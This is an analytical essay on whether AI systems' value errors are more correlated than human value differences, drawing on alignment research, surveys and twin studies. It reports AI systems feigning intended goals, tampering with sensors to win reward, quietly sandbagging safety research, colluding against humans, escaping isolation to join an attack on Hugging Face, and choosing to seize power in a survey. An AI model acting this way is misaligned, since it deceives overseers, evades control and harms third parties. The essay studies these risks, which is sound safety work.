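# Whether AI systems' value errors are more correlated than human value differences

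## The question and the ideas behind it

AI safety researchers worry that advanced AI systems will end up with values slightly different from the ones their developers intended. By almost any account of what is right, people don't have exactly the right values either. Suppose a panel of five AI systems must agree on how to use a very large resource, such as a century's income from a new source of energy, and a panel of five people must agree on how to use another of the same size. If everyone on both panels has slightly wrong values, which panel's mistakes are more likely to offset one another?

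Whether the five people or the five AI systems have more correlated value errors depends on how people and AI systems came by their values, and on what counts as a mistake. The people's errors may have little to do with each other: one person favours their own country, another forgets about animals, and a third would spend far too much on opera. The AI systems may all lean the same way after similar training. But the five people may instead all care too little about strangers and about anyone born after 2200, while AI systems from rival companies may have picked up quite different quirks.

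### Value errors and compromises

A value error is the gap between what an agent values and a stated reference standard, such as one person's values, idealized human values or a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. It differs from a mistake about facts. Two people who both want fewer children to die of malaria can run a trial to settle which vaccine works, but the trial won't resolve a disagreement that arises because one of them cares less about children who live far away.

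Some of an agent's value error may be common to its whole population. This is its shared error, and the rest is its individual error. If all five members of a panel neglect future generations and one also wants to spend too much on opera, pooling their preferences reduces the effect of the opera lover's individual error, because the other four don't have it. Pooling doesn't correct the neglect of future generations, which is an error all five share.

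"Compromise" here means any procedure by which agents with different values settle on an outcome, such as averaging their wishes, voting, granting each other vetoes, trading, dividing the resource or merging their goals into one. Such procedures need not give everyone an equal say. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that bargains reflect the parties' power, even when this conflicts with people's intuitions about fairness. In its model, two well-informed states prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, and each gets a share roughly equal to its chance of winning that war. If one member of a five-member panel holds most of the power, the panel's compromise will therefore mostly reproduce that member's errors, however varied the other four are. The two panels of five are easier to compare if every member has equal power.

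### Why a small error might matter

It matters whether small value errors offset because the worry is that a capable agent pursuing a goal as hard as it can could turn a small error into great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "edge instantiation" for the tendency of a maximized goal to be met by an extreme outcome that its author did not intend. His standard example starts from a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of smiles regardless of their size, so the plan with the most smiles makes each one as small as possible. A rule against microscopic faces would not help much, because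 the highest-scoring remaining plan is likely to be something else its author did not intend.

Value fragility is the broader claim that a future intensely optimized for values slightly different from one's own would be worth little by one's own standards. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that losing any one of several components of human values would ruin the future. Without the dislike of boredom, for instance, the best future by the remaining values might be one perfect experience repeated endlessly.

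How much error a compromise has to cancel depends on whether value is fragile. Cancelling half of a panel's error is worthwhile if value is not fragile, but if it is, the result may still be worthless.

### How far apart people already are

Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, questioned the fragility claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that people probably differ in their values however much they reflect, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. An AI system whose values fell inside that region would leave a given person no worse off, in expectation, than a future controlled by some other human. One person's reflection might also end in different places depending on accidents along the way, so a slightly misaligned AI system could have the same values as some version of that person after reflection.

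Grace makes an exception for someone who thinks a future built on their own values would be vastly better than one built on a neighbour's, and who had expected to control a small share of the future. That person could lose a great deal to an AI system inside the region, though Grace adds that they have more general problems than AI.

Whether AI systems would land inside the region depends on what Grace calls *d*, the distance between the values a system acquires and the human values its developers aimed for. She gives several reasons to expect *d* to be small. If people learn their values largely from examples, the variation in human values comes from a process like machine learning, and a machine can learn more accurately with more data. She also thinks the boredom example is misleading, because leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when writing down human values from memory, as a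 child drawing a face might leave out the nose. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. But she says the estimate could be badly wrong in one case. Training might produce a system that has quite different goals and feigns the intended ones until it is free to act, and then *d* could be almost any size.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agreed with part of this. Suppose an AI system gives every possible outcome a score *U′* that differs from its true score *U* by at most a small amount ε, and the system picks the outcome with the highest *U′*. At worst, it has overrated that outcome by ε and underrated the truly best one by ε. Its choice therefore falls short of the best by at most 2ε, so differences of this kind are harmless when ε is small.

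Jenner and Treutlein worry about a score that is nearly right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few. In their main example, an AI system tampers with every sensor so that people see a thriving world when the real one is in ruins. Developers who reward whatever human judges approve of will reward this too, because the judges see only the sensor readings. A system that searches hard for high scores therefore has an incentive to find this case. They also use the comparison with faces to support their own worry. A generator imitates existing faces, but the image that a face-detecting network scores highest is not a face.

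They suggest that differences between people look more like the harmless kind, since presumably everyone would dislike the tampering if they knew about it. That seems right for tampering but is less clear for other extremes. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) notes that some of his friends endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss, or of blissful lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky offered both as examples of lost value.

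The tampering case also bears on the two panels. If the fault lies in rewarding what looks good to human judges, then any system that developers train on such rewards is liable to the same fault, and a panel of five such systems may raise no objection. The judges wanted a thriving world and were mistaken only in believing they were looking at one. Training can turn their factual mistake into a value error, in a system whose goal is to make the readings look good.

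Grace's argument is about how far AI values are from human values and doesn't address the direction in which they differ. Five AI systems could all have values inside the human region but near the same edge of it. Each would then be as acceptable as a randomly chosen stranger, but a compromise among the five would be worse than one among five strangers from all over the region.

### The hope for a balance of power

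Another approach is to accept that every agent's values are somewhat off and rely on the agents to restrain each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post about artificial general intelligences, describes the prediction in *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, that a variety of AI systems will recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. On the panels, for example, a member who wanted to turn the whole resource into microscopic smiley faces would need the consent of four others, and would not get it unless they wanted the same thing.

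Yudkowsky does not think that many equally powerful AI systems with different goals would save anyone. According to the same post, one of his reasons is that such systems might cooperate so well that they function as a single agent and act toward humans like an unchecked government. This objection applies even if the systems share no errors and have no goals in common, as long as they can strike bargains that leave people out. Carlsmith also doubts that many agents with worthless goals would make the world much better than one would.

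Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to stating the separate objection about shared error. Some people hope that many AI systems could keep one another in check through a balance of power, as humans do. Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humans vary enormously, whereas AI companies broadly share their training and alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way." He adds that training is so expensive that all systems may descend from a very small number of base models. He is discussing whether well-behaved systems could restrain badly behaved ones, not averaging or bargaining over values. But his reasoning carries over fairly easily, because a flaw that made all the restraining systems fail together would also push all the members of a panel of AI systems in the same direction.

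People's errors can also be correlated, because humans vary enormously but share a common inheritance. Carlsmith lists shared bodies, genes, cognitive architectures and processes of acculturation, and doubts that these are enough to make human values safe for one another under extreme optimization. These shared features are also reasons why five people might all be wrong about the same thing. Neglect of strangers may be one such shared mistake, if it is a mistake at all. The contrast between varied humans and uniform machines therefore needs more support than the observation that humans disagree a lot.

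An estimate from the research group Forethought shows how much can depend on this question. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, leaving aside fairness and legitimacy, roughly ten thousand to a million powerholders would be best for reaching a nearly ideal future. The estimate assumes that the powerholders differ about as much as two randomly chosen living humans. Ten thousand copies of one AI model would not meet that assumption, and it is unclear whether ten thousand separately trained models would.

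### Agreement, error in common, and the size of the shared error

Much of the dispute conflates three questions, which are how much the members of a population agree, how much they err together, and how large their shared error is. A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the right share of the resource for people not yet born is 50 percent, and let the five members of each panel stand for their whole population, so that the panel's average error is the shared error.

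| Panel | Share each member wants (%) | Average (%) | Shared error (points) | Portion of squared error in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, far off | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 70 | 20 | over 99% |
| Close together, nearly right | 51, 52, 52, 52, 53 | 52 | 2 | 91% |
| Spread around the right answer | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Spread out, mostly too high | 40, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 70 | 20 | 50% |

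The last column is the square of the shared error divided by the average of the five members' squared errors. This ratio is a one-issue stand-in for error correlation, the degree to which two agents err on the same issues in the same direction. Measuring error correlation properly requires many issues.

In both close-knit panels, the members agree with each other and share almost all of their error. Yet one panel would use the resource nearly perfectly and the other would misdirect a fifth of it, so neither agreement nor error correlation is enough to tell them apart. The panel that is spread out and mostly too high has a much lower error correlation than the close-knit panel that is far off, and its members disagree far more, but the two panels' averages miss by the same 20 points. For anyone relying on a simple average, the size of the shared error ultimately matters most. Error correlation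 shows how much of their current error the members could remove by pooling.

The claims in the dispute address different ones of these questions. Grace's claim compares the size of a typical AI system's whole error, shared and individual together, with the distance between people. Amodei's worry about common techniques is that systems could err together, and he doesn't estimate how large a common failure would be. His remark that humans vary enormously is, taken by itself, about agreement, and would be just as true of a population that was spread out and mostly too high. A finding that AI models give more uniform answers to moral questions than people do is also about agreement. Without a reference standard, the uniform answers could be either the 70s or the 52s in the table.

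## The case that AI systems share their value errors

People who expect AI systems to share value errors point out that these systems get their values from a few sources: similar text, training methods and customers, and, increasingly, one another. Systems that are more closely related have more in common.

| Population | What its members have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Everything that training produced | Instructions, tasks, information, chance |
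| Versions from one developer | Most training text, raters and written rules; often the model they started from; older versions' outputs | Later training, size, revisions to the rules |
| Models from different developers | Much public text, similar preference training, some of each other's outputs, similar commercial incentives | The model they started from, private data, raters, written rules, the company's outlook |

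### Copies of one model

An AI company trains a model once and runs as many copies of it as its customers need. All the copies have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If those weights lead one copy to care too little about people not yet born, they will lead the others to do so too. The votes of five copies on a panel are therefore far from independent.

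Copies of a model don't always act alike, because models generate text partly at random and copies receive different instructions. Suppose the weights make every copy's proposed share for future people 20 points too low, while chance and instructions typically move each proposal up or down by 10 points. Averaging five copies' proposals would cut the effect of chance and instructions to about 4.5 points, but the average would still be about 20 points too low.

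*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. In one example, a thousand people ask Claude which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or worried about safety, but a few may mean harm. Askell and colleagues write that because so many people with different intentions send Claude messages, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices." They offer this as advice on weighing mixed intentions, but it also applies to value errors. A model that gives bad advice about overdoses repeats it to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor with the same fault harms her own patients.

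The values that copies express still vary a lot with the task. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied 308,210 subjective conversations from one week in February 2025, nearly all with one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and identified 3,307 distinct values. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. But a few values were common across tasks. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in more than a fifth of the conversations, while authenticity, the most common value among users, appeared in under 4 percent. That comparison may make Claude look more uniform than it is, because Huang and colleagues counted values that Claude stated or implied, but only those that users stated outright.

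An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how agents that are closely related behave when something goes wrong. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from the evaluation organization METR, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

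The agents' errors were correlated, because 700 agents would hardly have picked the same target separately. But some 500 agents stayed out of the attack. At least one of the agents judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

The incident is hard to interpret as evidence about copies, though. The agents ran on several different models, and they shared ideas and assigned each other work, so some of their agreement came from talking to each other rather than from shared weights. They were also a small and unusual group, since the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had mostly received impossible tasks. But 700 out of 1,200 may understate how alike they were. METR found that the vast majority of agents using the message board at the height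 of the attack took part in it, so many of the other 500 may not have been active then.

### Versions from one developer

Developers rarely build a new version of a model entirely from scratch. They may start from the same base model, which has been trained to predict large amounts of text but not yet to behave as an assistant. In the next stage, preference training, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters like flattery, the reward model will learn to score it highly and the assistant will learn to flatter. A developer that uses the same raters or the same reward model for two versions gives both of them this fault.

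Ordinary preference data makes such faults hard to spot, because it records which answer raters preferred but not why. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, released a dataset that tries to fix this by pairing contested questions with explicit statements of what the raters valued. Scores based on these statements showed that models in the GPT-5 family behaved differently from one another, so OpenAI's shared methods had not made them identical.

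A written rule can also lead several AI systems to share an error. Askell and colleagues say that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from it that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If a developer trained three versions of a model on the same bad rule, all three could acquire that wider error.

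A developer can also pass on errors by training one model on another's outputs. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training data, filter the text used for pretraining, label preferences and judge answers. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggest that reading the data before training on it may not be enough to catch bad values.

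Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but with an openly available Qwen model it worked for only four animals: the cat, the penguin, the panda and the phoenix.

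Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student had to share a base model. Zur and colleagues suggested that this is because a model's weights link otherwise unrelated words, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same base model would have the same links, so training it to produce those numbers would also make "owl" more likely. If this is right, versions from one developer are more exposed to this effect than models from rival companies, which usually train their own base models.

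Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and not when they retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on giving the student the same background instructions during the test as during training. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with the same instructions and 13 percent with none, compared with 9 percent before training.

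Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion that LoRA is responsible. They trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with all its weights retrained named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on did so 87 percent of the time. But other methods of holding a student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect. So did more data, and with orders of magnitude more lists, retraining all the weights produced the effect too. This is a mild concern for developers, since they train on far more data than these experimenters used.

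Still, a fondness for cats is barely a value error. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tried the standard method on more complex biases, such as the view that AI is superior to humans, and failed to transfer them. Even simple preferences passed to the student in only one of the four models tested. The experiments show that a trait can pass between related models through data that looks harmless, but they are weak evidence that anything as complex as a neglect of future generations passes this way.

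*Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, compares the values that three Claude models expressed in 309,815 conversations. Researchers had Claude label the values, then placed each model on four scales. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward deference. The researchers describe the differences between models as small relative to the variation across conversations, but detectable, and users do complain that Opus 4.7 hedges more.

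However, these scales can't reveal an error that all three models share, because they measure each model's distance from the average over all the conversations. That removes whatever the models have in common. If all three cared too little about animals, their positions would look the same as if none did.

### Models from different developers

Rival companies train their models on much of the same public text, such as websites, books and computer code. If the people who wrote it neglect the interests of animals and people not yet born, who wrote none of it, models from every company may learn to neglect those interests too. This suggests that a panel of systems from five companies may do little better than a panel from one. It doesn't show that a panel of AI systems would do worse than a panel of people, because people would share this error.

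Preference training is also similar across the industry. An answer that merely looks good can fool raters at any company, although the quirks of particular raters should differ between companies. The sensor tampering that Jenner and Treutlein describe would earn a high reward at any company whose judges saw only the sensor readings. Using several reward models instead of one removes only the errors that the models don't share.

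Training on other models' outputs could also spread value errors between rival companies' models. Subliminal learning is weaker when the models have different base models, but it may not disappear. Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between such models, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for animals, trees and colours passed between small models that differed in their initial weights, training text or architecture.

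Ordinary prose is probably a more important channel than lists of numbers. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues describe and repeat, a teacher model that favoured something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. The experimenters removed every answer that referred to the United Kingdom or seemed to favour it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including some with a different base model. Later investigators found that these answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and AI judges could often identify. If a company trained its model on essays and advice from a rival's model without such a filter, its model would presumably pick up much more of the rival model's preferences.

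Commercial incentives give companies similar aims. Each wants customers to return and wants to avoid lawsuits and bad headlines. Askell and colleagues, for example, call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, ask it to weigh legal and reputational harm to the company, and tell it not to volunteer personal opinions on subjects such as abortion. They also warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and say they don't want Claude to be like this. Competitors who sell to the same customers have the same reasons for caution and the same temptation to please users too much.

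There is some evidence that models from different companies share faults. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) describes a test that gave models matching requests on left-wing and right-wing topics, then measured whether each model kept the same tone and whether it was equally helpful. None of the leading models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude, scored well on both measures.

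The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* reports a starker example, in which the nonprofit CivAI put ethical and political questions to 20 models. One question described a corrupt government that rigs elections and makes dissidents disappear, where decades of peaceful protest have failed. Most models chose to overthrow the government and seize power themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, but The Decoder explains that it was objecting to the limited options. Someone who thinks AI systems should never seize power would consider this a serious error shared by models from several companies. However, it is uncertain how many of them would still choose to seize power if they could propose an option of their own.

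Shared errors are dangerous partly because they look like confirmation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* compares AI agents checking each other's work to several engineers inspecting a bridge. Their agreement is evidence that the bridge is sound if they are independent, but if they all had the same bad teacher, it may only show what they were taught. Kim and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answer on tests, which suggests that this problem is real for factual errors. A value error shared by a panel of models would be at least as hard to catch, since value questions usually have no answer key.

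### How much developers' choices matter

The main reply is that developers make different choices, so their models differ. One company might train its model to admit ignorance, for example, while another trains its model to attempt every question. Suppose four companies' models guess on 5, 10, 50 and 55 percent of the questions they can't answer correctly.

Guessing is partly a matter of values, because it depends on how a model weighs offering an answer against admitting ignorance. But errors of very different sizes don't necessarily offset one another. If a model should never guess, all four models err in the same direction, and their average guessing rate is 30 percent. Adding a fifth model couldn't bring that average down to zero, because no model can have a guessing rate below zero.

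Real models' political answers follow a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports tests in which 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left. Whether the lean is an error depends on the reference standard. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Measured against majority opinion in the United States, which is only one possible standard, the models differ much more in how far they err than in which direction.

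Other differences do involve direction. When CivAI asked its 20 models to choose a favourite person, almost all of them chose Mahatma Gandhi, but the latest Grok models always chose Musk. Grok 4.1 Fast explained its choice by citing Musk's role in creating it. The Decoder reported that an older model, Grok-3, had preferred Gandhi. A change xAI made between versions evidently outweighed whatever Grok had in common with the other models. A varied panel also handles loyalty to a founder well, because five models from five companies that each favoured their own founder would at least disagree about whom to favour.

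Grok is not the only model whose outlook resembles its maker's. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in *npj Artificial Intelligence* which found that models tend to reflect the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. If so, a panel of models from several countries should share less error than one from a single city, though its members could still share any errors their makers have in common.

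*The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have used since 1981 to map moral beliefs in about 100 countries. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were very similar despite coming from developers on different continents, while DeepSeek R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash were far apart. This suggests that the company a model comes from matters less than the details of its training. Even so, most of the models occupied the same corner of the map. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that they were generally more secular and more in favour of personal freedom than Western countries are, with Grok again an exception.

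Versions from one company could also differ in serious faults. Suppose a developer's newest model quietly does worse work on safety research, but the previous version does not. A panel that included both versions would have some chance of exposing the fault, and a much better chance than five copies of the newest model.

Some apparent differences in values between models may only be differences in how readily they answer questions. When researchers at Transformer Lab compared models with Canadians and Americans, Claude refused every question about values unless told to answer as a Canadian or an American, while Grok answered almost all of them. One of the researchers, Asaria, told The Logic that design and fine-tuning may influence a model's behaviour as much as its original training data. Even if so, a model that declines to give an opinion could still act on the same values as one that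 gives it.

In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by asking models to choose between two people, companies or countries. For example, they ask which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. They present each pair in both orders, in case the model favours whichever option comes first, and turn thousands of choices into a ranking using the mathematics behind chess ratings. They report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed."

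This finding concerns which people, companies and countries rank well, and it would hold even if every model produced the same ranking. The Center for AI Safety publishes a separate ranking for each model, so anyone can calculate how closely two models agree. A low correlation would be good evidence that developers' choices matter, but a high one would leave open whether the models share errors or are all correct.

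### Building diverse systems on purpose

If ordinary competition doesn't produce enough variety, developers could try to create it deliberately. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil propose this in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (*PNAS Nexus*). They start from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. They infer that nobody can fully predict a sufficiently general AI system and that some misalignment is therefore unavoidable. They prefer many agents with different ways of reasoning and ethical priorities, so that no single agent can dominate unchallenged.

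The inference is hasty. Turing's result rules out a method that works for every possible program, but it doesn't prevent us from understanding a particular program well enough. The proposal doesn't really depend on this inference, since diversity could be useful even if misalignment were only likely.

The experiment is also less helpful than it first appears, because it tested its two groups of models differently. *New research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the groups debated ten topics, such as human genetic engineering and universal basic income, in 1,029 comments. One group consisted of commercial models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini and Grok. The other consisted of open models with fewer restrictions, including Mistral, Qwen and the very small TinyLlama. A human expert acted as the contrarian who tried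 to shift opinions in the commercial group, while other models did so in the open group. The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models changed theirs more and varied more in their behaviour.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat the open models' flexibility as a source of diversity, but agents that are easily swayed are not independent. A single persuasive contrarian could push five of them into the same error, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident may have pushed one another. The experiment also measured shifts in tone and opinion without a reference standard, so it can't show whether the more varied group's shared errors were smaller. Dolan quotes Zenil calling the results a proof of principle.

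Diversity can also make a panel worse. Suppose the right share of a resource to give future people is 50 percent, and four panel members each want to give 52 percent. If a fifth member joins who wants to give 90 percent, the panel becomes much more diverse, but its average moves from 52 to almost 60 percent. A new member is useful if its error offsets the error the others share, or if its own error is small. Designers who don't know what the shared error is can't easily choose members that offset it.

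Gradient Institute recommends varying the underlying model, the training approach, the prompts and the reasoning framework, and adding checks that don't rely on language models, such as human review. Changing the prompts is easy but leaves the weights the same, so it does nothing about an error that all copies of a model share. Using different underlying models helps more, and training a system from scratch on different text with different raters would help even more. But that training is very expensive, and customers who want the best model have little reason to pay for one that performs worse, even if its errors are different.

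An easier approach is to give each system a different written specification, such as its own constitution. This could help if the errors come from the specification, because constitutions written by five groups would probably differ in some of their mistakes, just as five people would. But a constitution only describes what a developer intends, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution. If the errors arise later, in training, because raters reward whatever looks good to them, two companies could start with very different constitutions and still train the same errors into their models.

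One developer's specification may also influence other developers' models. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the constitution and all the discussion of it will spread through the training data of future models, including other developers' models, and that there is no clean way to filter it out. A rival's model may therefore learn some of what Anthropic wanted, mistakes included, whatever its own developer writes.

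## The case that people share their value errors too

People have common ancestors, though no common developer, and billions of them grew up with one of a handful of religious and legal traditions. Everyone who could sit on the human panel is also a living adult human, and so stands to gain if the panel spends its resource on living adult humans.

### Evolved partiality

Natural selection can favour a gene for helping relatives because they may carry the same gene. By the biologist William Hamilton's inequality, it does so when *rB* > *C*, where *r* measures how closely the two are related, *B* is the relative's gain, and *C* is the helper's loss. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. A first cousin, with an *r* of one eighth, must gain more than eight times as much. Selection can also favour helping those who return favours or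 belong to the same alliance. But farm animals and people born after 2200 are not close relatives, and they can't return a favour.

Everyone's ancestors went through this selection, so some partiality towards family and allies is probably common to nearly all humans. Philosophers disagree about whether an evolved preference is an error, and Sharon Street's work on evolution and ethics is central to that dispute. But this partiality is an error by any standard that counts strangers as much as relatives.

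Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) see morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, they predicted that seven kinds of behaviour would count as good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from around the world and found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign that the thief was not intimidated, though seven other passages about the Chuuk described them as approving of respect for property.

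The method explains some of this near-unanimity. Coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" as approval, and an anthropologist is unlikely to call something loyalty if the people who do it think it is wrong. The judgments also don't show how much weight each society gives each behaviour. In nine passages, helping family conflicted with helping the group. Two societies could approve of both and still disagree about whether a judge should acquit his brother.

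The coding instructions are more informative about shared error than the total is. Under these instructions, favouring one's family or group counted as helping it, as did going to war to defend the group. Not stealing counted as respect for property even if it applied only within the group. A society that favoured its own members at the expense of outsiders would therefore have counted as further evidence of agreement. Curry and colleagues also cite earlier data in which loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, and loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84.

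However, people who favour their own families favour different families. Suppose 100 families have equal claims on a resource, so that each should get 1 percent. A panel has five members, each from a different family, and each member wants to give 40 percent to their own family and divide the rest equally among all 100. If they average their wishes, each of their families gets 8.6 percent and each of the other 95 gets 0.6 percent. If the panel had one member from every family, each family would get 1 percent. Favouritism cancels out among the families represented on the panel, but all the members make the same error of giving too little to families that aren't represented.

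### Those without a seat

Some of those affected by people's decisions can never take part in them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that societies made much of their progress against discrimination and cruelty because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. People who don't yet exist can't protest either, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude.

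Living adults gain from cheap meat and from spending on themselves, but self-interest is probably not the only reason they neglect farmed animals and future generations. People also find it hard to care in proportion to the size of a problem. When researchers ask how much people would pay to save birds from drowning in oil, the answers are often much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If someone would change their answer after seeing both numbers, the error is more like a mistake in reasoning than a value error. But most people make it in the same direction, and it does the most harm to the largest groups, such as farmed animals and future generations.

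Religious and legal traditions cause a different pattern of shared error. A billion people can accept a rule from a sacred text without ever comparing it with the alternatives, while people in other traditions may never have accepted it. Countries with similar religions have more similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. Traditions also change under pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which ended polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Agreement reached this way gives little independent support to the shared view, much like agreement among AI models that learned from one another's outputs.

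### What surveys across cultures find

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked website visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' species, age, sex and social status. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On average, a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed when they were grouped by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

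Whether the preference for the young is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. In 2017, a German government ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age in such dilemmas. By that standard, all these groups err in the same direction, and a compromise among them would too. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible would consider the preference roughly right.

Awad and colleagues also found differences between countries, mostly in the strength of people's preferences. They grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters: Western, Eastern (which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan), and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

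The clusters can't show shared error, because Awad and colleagues first rescaled each preference relative to the average across countries. The scales that Anthropic used to compare its Claude models have the same limitation. The sample is also unusual, since the respondents chose to take part and were probably more interested in technology than their neighbours. No scenario had more than five characters on either side, so the preference for saving more lives doesn't show that people's concern grows in proportion to the number of lives when millions are at stake.

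Surveys about broader values also find a lot of agreement. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined data from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Autonomy, close relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Only values about conformity showed the pattern expected if culture determined values, with people agreeing within a country and differing between countries.

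For most values, then, nationality is a poor guide to what a person cares about. Choosing panel members from five countries instead of one would add less variety than it seems to, because much of the variety already exists within each country. It would help most with questions about obedience and tradition.

People who agree on broad values can still disagree about specific rules. For example, two people might both value close relationships highly but disagree about what their relatives may do in public. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of appropriate behaviour. The norms varied between societies, though they had generally become more permissive.

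### What twin studies can and can't reveal

Twin studies help explain why people differ. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar attitudes than fraternal twins, genes probably account for some of the variation. The simplest estimate of heritability, the proportion of variation due to genetic differences, is twice the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations.

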